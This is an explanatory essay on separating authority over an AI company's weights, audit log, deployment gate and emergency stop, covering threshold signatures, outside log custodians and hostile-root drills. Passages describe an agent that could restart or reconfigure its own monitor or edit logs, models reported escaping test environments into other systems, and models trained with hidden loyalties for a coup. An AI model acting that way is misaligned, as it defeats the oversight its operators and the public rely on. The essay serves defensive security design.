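Cathedral's agents came from outside, but AI companies also give agents access to their internal systems. Such an agent needs an application identity, just as a backup program does. Suppose the fictional company lets a coding agent repair its cloud servers. The program that monitors the agent runs on the same servers and logs in through the same identity provider. The agent's permission to repair servers may then also let it restart the monitor or change its settings, even though nobody intended that.

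An agent could also gain that power indirectly, by adding a credential to the monitor's account, as the attackers did with Huntress's security product after the ConnectWise theft. A reviewer who looked only at the agent's permissions would miss this.

The threat of dismissal or prosecution does not deter an AI agent as it might a human administrator. A company may also run thousands of copies of one model, and a malicious instruction that misleads one copy may mislead the others. If one copy writes a change and another approves it, the change passes through two accounts, but the same weakness could affect both decisions.

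Anthropic reported in 2025 that it used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. This is a reasonable way to save engineers' time, as long as Claude cannot decide which files count as routine. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may hide material in code to mislead AI reviewers. Their draft keeps experiments that AI models run on their own outside the weight enclaves, which puts some distance between the agents and the weights. The draft describes misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a distinct form of insider threat, but leaves specific measures against it to later versions.

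According to Tangermann, several leading AI companies admitted in 2026 that their models had escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an analysis by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, discusses an agent that escaped and reached systems where it could log in. The firm advises companies to find out what their agents can reach, control their credentials and monitor outgoing data.

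Lowenstein Sandler also points out that the organisation whose agent caused the harm may hold the best record of such an incident, and may not look at it until an outsider prompts it to. WorkOS learned what caused its October breach because the researcher responsible came forward with matching records. If the agent can edit those records, or its operator prefers not to search them, the victim may never find out the cause.

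### Outside auditors

An outside auditor could supply that prompt. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines follow from voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Trump in September.

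Neither deadline by itself gives an auditor independent access to a company's logs. The auditor could still be given only a summary from the security team, or an account on the logging system that the company's administrator can restrict or close, and would then depend on the people the audit is supposed to check. The January standards could require companies to send auditors a copy of each important record as soon as the system creates it, so that nobody inside the company could later change every copy.

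The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. A contract signed in December could limit the auditor to reviewing documents and interviewing staff. Even a limited audit can be useful, since Anthropic reported in 2025 that outside audits had led to important suggestions for the design of its ASL-3 controls. But an auditor would need to see the live permission records in the identity provider and the cloud console, including senior executives' roles, to find out whether one administrator could defeat several safeguards.

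## Separating the roots of authority in an AI deployment

Computer scientists have had a rule against concentrated authority since at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder listed separation of privilege among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The principle is that, where feasible, a lock should need two keys. Its owner can then give the keys to different people, programs or organisations, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the rule that two people must give the command to fire a nuclear weapon.

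They also described how to look for hidden authority. To find out whether a user called O'Hara could read a file, an engineer checks whether O'Hara may read it, then whether O'Hara may change the list of readers, then whether O'Hara may change who controls that list, and so on. At the fictional AI company, most administrators would not be on the list of readers but would be able to change it.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules. The principles can conflict. One is to keep the design as simple and small as possible, but adding a second lock with its own key holders makes it more complicated.

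### Safeguards against the people in charge

Companies tend to write two-person rules with ordinary employees in mind. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that an AI company's security must also withstand its most senior executives. They fear that a small group could use very capable AI to seize control of a country. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

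1. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse.
2. AI systems that outperform the best human experts could replace those people, and a developer could make the systems obey one person.
3. A chief executive could order such systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which might later run government offices or weapons.
4. Senior executives may already have the permissions to do this, or can demand them. Controls that stop only junior staff therefore miss the most dangerous insiders.

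Steps 2 and 3 are forecasts about AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. Step 4 is useful even to readers who reject those forecasts, because an executive who wanted to sell a copy of the weights or release a model that had failed its safety tests would need much the same permissions.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI can do all the work. They also suggest taking a fingerprint of the weights immediately after training, storing it in several safe places and checking it regularly. This would expose later tampering, but not a loyalty trained into the model before the first fingerprint.

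They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. However, a leader cannot remove government oversight single-handedly, and colleagues are more likely to defend a measure that they understand and that demands little of them. They add that some leaders might only consider seizing power if they saw an easy opportunity. This claim about leaders is hard to test, but the point about colleagues is a good reason to keep the separate authorities few and convenient.

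### Five questions about each safeguard

The fictional company has four safeguards: limits on access to the weights, an audit log, a deployment gate and an emergency stop. Saltzer and Schroeder's check is easier to apply as five questions. In the original design, each question has the same answer for all four safeguards.

| Question | Answer for all four safeguards |
|---|---|
| Who logs users in? | The company's identity provider |
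| Who can change the rules? | The tenant's administrator |
| Who can erase evidence of a change? | The tenant's administrator |
| Who can restore lost access? | The help desk, which resets logins at the identity provider |
| Who hosts the machines? | One cloud provider |

So all twenty answers are shared. Companies probably overlook the fourth question most often, because resetting a login seems like a service to staff rather than a power over them. Attackers exploited that power in 2023 by calling help desks and persuading them to reset Okta administrators' logins.

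### Redesigning the four safeguards

The company starts with the audit log because staff can use it to detect when another safeguard has failed. Each machine sends its log entries, as it creates them, to an outside custodian such as an auditing firm. The custodian has its own logins and stores the entries with a different cloud provider. The company's machines can add entries but cannot change or delete them, and both organisations keep signed hash-tree summaries, so either can detect later tampering by the other.

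An intruder could still stop new entries from arriving. Each machine therefore numbers its entries and sends a short one every minute, even when nothing has happened. If the custodian receives nothing for five minutes, or notices a missing number, its staff telephone named people at the company, because the intruder might read or delete an email. Network faults will cause some false alarms.

An intruder who fully controlled a machine could keep sending correctly numbered entries about harmless events. To make this harder, the cloud provider separately sends its own records to the custodian, and the custodian compares them with the machine's entries.

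Log entries also need enough detail. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on practices at Google, recommends narrow tools that each perform one task, because the log can then record exactly what someone did. If the log shows only that an engineer opened an unrestricted session on a server, a reviewer learns very little about what happened next. Some tools record the commands typed in a session, but a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many of them.

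For the deployment gate, the company gives release keys to five people whom the tenant's administrator cannot replace. They sign a new version once it has passed its safety tests, and the serving machines load only versions with enough valid signatures. Barrett and colleagues suggest a similar division for configuration files, in which one system signs a file and another distributes it. Someone who takes over the distribution system then cannot use it to send a malicious file to every server.

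The administrator might respond by replacing the software that checks the signatures. The company therefore encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key in a key manager in its own building. The key manager checks each machine's attestation before releasing the key, and only the release key holders can change the list of approved software. The administrator can still add a reader to the storage area, but the new reader gets an encrypted file.

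Next, the company slows down the process of adding administrators and identity providers. Intruders in the SolarWinds and Okta campaigns connected their own identity providers to victims' tenants, and some promoted accounts to powerful roles. The company therefore gives a new administrator or identity provider no authority until two days have passed and the custodian has approved the change after telephoning two people it knows. All existing administrators receive a notice, and any of them can cancel the request.

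Removing an administrator takes effect immediately, because a stolen account can do damage in minutes. But a hostile administrator could use this to remove everyone else, so removing any of the last three administrators also requires the custodian's approval. The login service has to enforce these rules itself, because an intruder can ignore a waiting period that exists only in the staff handbook.

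The company lets any one root of authority stop the model in an emergency but requires several people to restart it. An administrator, the custodian, the cloud provider or any release key holder can give the stop order. The key manager also issues the serving machines a permission that lasts ten minutes, and they shut down if it is not renewed. If an administrator blocks the stop order, the model runs for ten minutes at most. If the administrator then starts new machines, the key manager will not give them the decryption key until three of the five holders have signed a restart.

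These rules suit a company that would rather lose a day's revenue than have its weights stolen. They would be much less suitable for a hospital whose doctors relied on the model, because one angry or careless key holder could cause an outage. A stop also cannot recover a copy of the weights that has already left the company's systems.

The table repeats the five questions for the new design. "Shared" marks an answer that applies to more than one safeguard.

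| Question | Limits on access to the weights | Audit log | Deployment gate | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who logs users in? | Company's identity provider for the encrypted file, attestation for the key | Custodian | Nobody, since machines check the holders' signatures | Separate emergency credentials |
| Who can change the rules? | Release key holders (shared) | Custodian | Release key holders (shared) | Release key holders (shared) |
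| Who can erase evidence? | Custodian (shared) | Custodian (shared) | Custodian (shared) | Custodian (shared) |
| Who can restore lost access? | Release key holders (shared) | Custodian | Release key holders (shared) | Release key holders (shared) |
| Who hosts the machines? | Main cloud provider (shared) for the file, the company for the key | A second cloud provider | Main cloud provider (shared) | Main cloud provider (shared) |

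Thirteen of the twenty answers are still shared. The custodian could destroy the evidence for every safeguard but could not use that power to reach the weights or release a model. The main cloud provider still hosts the serving machines, where the weights are readable in memory, so the company depends on the chips' memory protection and on the provider's good behaviour.

The release key holders control the rules of three safeguards, which makes them a new shared root. The company could appoint a different group for each safeguard, but it might struggle to find fifteen suitable people. Instead, it makes sure that no single holder can use that authority alone.

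### How three of five people can share a key

If a company splits a key into parts and needs all of them to use it, losing one part means losing the key. This happened to the International Association for Cryptologic Research, an academic society, in its 2025 election. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the society's explanation that three trustees each held part of the key for decrypting the votes. Decryption required all three parts so that two trustees could not conspire to read or change the result. One trustee lost his part, and nobody could count the votes. The society decided to rerun the election and require only two of three trustees for decryption.

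Secret sharing lets a group choose how many shares are needed to recover a secret. In the best-known method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, that number depends on the shape of a curve. Exactly one curve of the form y = a + bx + cx² passes through any three points with different values of x, but many such curves pass through two.

Suppose the key is 7. The company picks two random numbers, 3 and 2, and uses the curve y = 7 + 3x + 2x². Each holder receives one point on it.

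| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share (y) | 12 | 21 | 34 | 51 | 72 |

The key is the value of y when x is 0. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can find it by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Any other three holders use different multipliers and get the same answer. Two holders cannot work it out, because every possible key fits some curve through both of their points. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime number, since with ordinary whole numbers two holders could learn something about the key.

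When three holders combine their shares, the machine they use briefly has the whole key. Threshold signatures avoid this. Each holder uses a share to produce part of a signature, and any three parts combine into a complete one. If the holders also generate the key jointly, it never has to exist in one place. Shoup (2025) describes a simple building block for doing this, intended for committees of up to about 13 people.

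Shoup's method also supports resharing, in which the holders receive new shares of the same key. Old and new shares do not work together, so if the holders destroy their old shares, a thief has to steal three shares between one resharing and the next.

A similar method works for decryption. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) describe systems in which t of k holders can decrypt a message together, while t − 1 holders learn nothing about it. They add that researchers still define security for such systems in different ways, even as NIST prepares standards. A cautious company could give its five release key holders ordinary, separate keys and have the serving machines count valid signatures. This needs no new mathematics and shows who signed, but it would not work for a shared decryption key.

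### Misuse, lockout and a common superior

Suppose that each of the five holders has an independent 0.05 probability of being compromised in a given year. There are ten ways to choose three holders from five, so the probability that exactly three are compromised is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.00113.

Adding the much smaller probabilities for four and five gives about 0.0012. If each holder also has a 0.05 chance of being unavailable, the chance of a lockout is the same, because the company cannot sign anything once three holders are missing. The next table shows how the two risks change with the number of signatures required.

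| Signatures required | Chance that enough holders are compromised | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.23 | 0.0000003 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.023 | 0.00003 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00003 | 0.023 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.23 |

The first row fits the emergency stop, where being unable to act is worse than acting by mistake. The drawback is a 0.23 chance that somebody could misuse the stop. For releases and restarts, three of five is a reasonable compromise.

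With the same inputs, requiring two of the cryptographers' three trustees instead of all three would cut the chance of a lockout from about 0.14 to 0.007, but raise the chance that enough trustees are compromised from about 0.0001 to 0.007. It would also give up the original aim of preventing any two from conspiring.

These figures all assume that the holders fail independently. Now suppose that they all report to one chief executive, and that there is a 0.002 chance that the executive orders them to sign something improper and they obey. The probability of misuse becomes

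0.002 + 0.998 × 0.00116 ≈ 0.0032.

The executive accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total. Requiring five signatures from nine holders would reduce the independent part to about 0.00003, but the total would still be 0.0020. Adding more of the executive's subordinates as holders could not lower it further.

Choosing different holders helps more. If the executive commands only two of the five holders, an improper order succeeds only if at least one of the other three is also compromised, which has a probability of about 0.14. The executive's contribution falls from 0.002 to about 0.0003, and the total falls to about 0.0014.

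A shared superior is one coupling factor, and shared device management is another. Barrett and colleagues warn that in a large organisation all the approvers often use the same centrally managed computers, so an attacker who can compromise one may be able to compromise them all. For very risky operations, they recommend a further confirmation on a specially protected phone. The fictional company could also have its holders use devices from different makers, with no common administrator.

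Commercial approval tools often draw the approvers from one system. North Pole Security's *Multi-Party Approval*, the manual for a product that manages Mac computers, describes how a sensitive request waits until enough of the product's administrators have approved it. This protects well against one stolen account, but it covers only the actions the customer selects. If the customer doesn't require approval for appointing administrators, one person might be able to create the other approvers.

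### Key holders under pressure

Separate keys are of little use if their holders cannot refuse to sign. Barrett and colleagues observe that an engineer may not want to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, and having an independent reviewer check a sample of approvals. They consider the system of little value if the technology and the social setting do not let people say no.

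At the fictional company, two of the five holders are employees. The other three work for a university, a law firm and an insurer. Replacing any of the five requires three holders' signatures and a month's public notice. An executive who dismissed both employees would still need a third signature to appoint their successors.

The executive would have other options, such as refusing to pay the outside holders or ordering staff to build a second service without any of the checks. Weights that are already encrypted would stay out of reach, but the next model's weights would not, unless the same rules covered training. The arrangement is far from guaranteed to stop a determined leader, but it forces them to take longer and involve more people, any of whom might object or report it.

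Outside holders also become targets. A small law firm may have weaker security than an AI company, and criminals can threaten holders as well as steal from them. A holder should be able to report a theft or threat safely and have the group issue new shares.

The log custodian is a more tempting target, because its records may contain customers' details and show how the company's systems are laid out. The company could encrypt the contents of each entry and leave only its number, time and source readable. The custodian could then still raise the alarm when entries stopped, but it could not investigate an entry until the company or an auditor decrypted it.

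### Releases that outsiders can inspect

Three key holders may still sign a harmful release because somebody has deceived them or because they agree with it. Software companies already use three methods that could help prevent or expose this.

| Method | What it makes difficult | What one authority may still control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent builds, which SolarWinds adopted after its breach | Tampering in one build system, because its output would differ from the others | The source code that every build uses |
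| A public release log | Running a secret version or denying it later | The decision to release |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Sending users' data to a server that runs unlisted software | Approval of the software on both the server and the user's device |

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the check on releases works like this:

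1. Apple records a fingerprint of every production release in a public log that allows additions but no undetected removals.
2. Each server proves, by attestation, which software it is running.
3. The user's device compares the server's fingerprint with the log.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed the check can read it.

Because the device refuses to use an unlisted release, an Apple administrator could not quietly install a special version on the servers and have phones send it data.

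Outsiders can test much of this. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains how researchers can check the log's consistency, download each release and run it in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws, and $100,000 for a way to run software that attestation does not cover. It also publishes reports by independent auditors, and the latest covers the period to 30 April 2026.

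However, Apple approves the server software, runs the log and writes the phone software that checks them. Outsiders can object to a release but cannot block it. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software after logging a release, so a harmful version could be in use for weeks before researchers could examine it, although its fingerprint would remain in the log as evidence.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that it keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware involved. For components that could leak users' data, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent suppliers. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Google and Apple developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect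 that layer too.

InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) lists hardware protections from three companies: Nvidia's for the AI chips, Intel's for the processors, and Google's Titan security chip. If each company protects a different component, a failure by any of them could be enough to expose data, so three suppliers do not necessarily provide three independent checks. Apple's requirement for two roots on the same component is more valuable, because an attacker would have to defeat both. Apple still has sole authority to approve the software. It planned to introduce the full set of protections gradually over the summer.

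An AI company could adopt the release log without publishing its models. The company would list the fingerprints of its weights and serving software in the log, and its customers' programs would reject any server whose fingerprints did not match. Competitors would learn when the company released a new version. The public would learn that the version existed but not whether it was safe, so the company would still need outside auditors with access to the model.

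### The case for one central login

Centralised access has serious advantages, and a company that splits everything may end up less secure. O'Reilly's *Identity and Access Management* argues that a cloud customer already has to trust its provider with its data, so the customer should make the most of that trust and avoid relying on further organisations. On this view, a separate login supplier is another company that an attacker could break into.

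A second organisation increases the risk if either one could open the data alone, but reduces it if both have to agree. The custodian in the redesigned company cannot read the weights, so it adds little risk of theft, and the records it holds survive a break-in at the main provider.

Barrett and colleagues recommend a shared authorisation system for practical reasons. Engineers at Google can make two-party authorisation available in every service with one change to a common library. Without that library, each team would write its own version, and some would make mistakes. Barrett and colleagues also favour a central team for detecting break-ins, because an attacker may move between departments, each of which sees only a couple of odd events.

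The best argument against separation is that more accounts give staff more chances to leave one open. Suppose staff have a 3 per cent chance of failing to close any given account when an employee leaves. A former employee with one central account has a 3 per cent chance of keeping access, but with four separate accounts, the chance that at least one stays open is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11 per cent. Cloudflare overlooked four credentials out of thousands after the Okta breach, and an intruder used them.

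But the forgotten account at the divided company gives access to only one safeguard, while the central account might give access to all four. Separation makes small failures more common and total failure rarer. This is a poor tradeoff for most office systems, so the fictional company keeps single sign-on for email, payroll and ordinary engineering. It separates only the few permissions to change a safeguard, which perhaps a dozen people hold, and checks the list of holders every month.

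The company can also centralise monitoring without centralising control. Its security team receives copies of the records from the key manager, the custodian and the cloud provider and can search them together, but it has no permission to change anything at the source.

### Emergency access, cost and speed

One of these controls will eventually fail and lock out the people who need to repair it. Engineers call an emergency route around such a failure "break-glass" access. Barrett and colleagues describe a break-glass mechanism that bypasses the authorisation system completely. They advise restricting it to the team responsible for keeping the service running, allowing its use only from rooms with extra physical security, monitoring every use and testing it regularly.

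An emergency access route is another root of authority, and it may be the most powerful one in the company. The British bank Monzo (2023) reduces the danger by having two engineers raise their permissions together for a limited time when no automated process can make an urgent change. Apple went further with Private Cloud Compute and left out remote access to running servers, even for serious outages, arguing that a company cannot easily limit what an engineer does with such access during an emergency.

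Apple's choice is safer for users' data but makes faults harder to diagnose. The fictional company could use Monzo's approach for its ordinary servers and Apple's for the machines that hold readable weights. If one of those machines fails, staff erase it and start another from a signed release. Emergency access does not include the custodian's logs or the release keys, so nobody can use an outage to justify access to everything.

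Frequent use of emergency access would weaken the arrangement. Google's teams usually review their own emergency access, because colleagues can tell whether a person needed an unusual file. But colleagues may be lenient with a friend, and an outside reviewer may be lenient in the hope of being hired again. Having both review the same records seems sensible for access that could affect the model weights.

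Microsoft gives its administrators separate, locked-down computers for sensitive work, partly to prevent thieves from reusing stolen credentials. Barrett and colleagues found that maintaining two computers for each person was expensive, and that people neglected the second set once managers stopped paying attention. For the fictional company, with five key holders and a handful of administrators, the expense is probably small compared with the value of the model. A start-up with six engineers might reasonably do less, beginning with outside logs and a locked backup.

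Requiring several people to sign also slows urgent repairs. If researchers discover a dangerous flaw on a Sunday night, the company needs three holders who are awake and have their devices with them. It can choose holders in different time zones and have them approve one earlier version in advance, so that staff can return to it immediately. The holders must withdraw that approval if somebody finds a flaw in the older version, or an attacker could bring the flaw back. Anyone can still stop the model while the company waits for signatures.

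### A drill with one hostile root

The fictional company cannot tell from a diagram whether its separation works, so twice a year it runs a test that assumes one root of authority is under hostile control. This is a narrower version of the test that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, in which a designated team attacks the whole system under the most realistic conditions possible, trying both to reach an unrestricted model and to insert a secret loyalty.

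An outside observer picks one root of authority, and the security team writes down which safeguards it expects to keep working if that root is compromised. A small group then receives the root's real permissions in a copy of the deployment, where a file of random numbers replaces the weights. For 48 hours, the group tries to read the file, hide its actions, release a marked test version, and keep that version running after a stop order. The staff on duty do not know the date in advance.

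The copy must have the same permissions as the live system, including forgotten accounts and temporary exceptions, because a cleaned-up copy would make the live system look safer than it is. Before the drill, the observer compares the two sets of permission records and notes every difference.

The next table gives the team's predictions.

| Hostile root | Limits on access to the weights | Audit log | Deployment gate | Emergency stop |
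|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant administrator | Hold, if the chips' memory protection does | Old entries survive, and an alarm sounds if new ones stop | Holds | Works within ten minutes |
| Main cloud provider | Doubtful, because its staff can open the servers | Survives, but may lack the provider's own actions | Doubtful | Doubtful if the provider already has a readable copy |
| Log custodian | Hold | Lost or unreliable | Holds | Works, but the custodian can also stop the service |
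| One release key holder | Hold | Survives | Holds | Works, but the holder can also stop the service |
| Chief executive who commands the administrators and two key holders | Hold unless a third holder agrees | Survives | Holds unless a third holder agrees | Works, but a restart needs only one more signature |

The observer records what happened to each safeguard, how long it took and who noticed. A safeguard can fail to prevent an action but still expose it, so the observer records separately whether it prevented the action and whether it exposed it. If the group runs out of time before testing something, the observer writes "not tested" instead of a pass.

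The company cannot make its cloud provider misbehave, so engineers have to analyze that row on paper. They can still test part of it by cutting off the main cloud without warning and checking whether the custodian raises the alarm.

The test in the chief executive's row requires the chief executive's cooperation, and its results should go to the board. One of the executive's assistants calls a key holder with an urgent and plausible request to sign the test version. Key holders know that drills take place but not when. A holder who refuses must be certain of facing no penalty, even if the request turns out to be genuine.

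Each drill ends with a restart. Three holders have to find their devices, confirm with one another what they are signing, and bring the copy back into service. The observer then asks the other two holders to sign as well, because a holder may have lost a key months ago without noticing.
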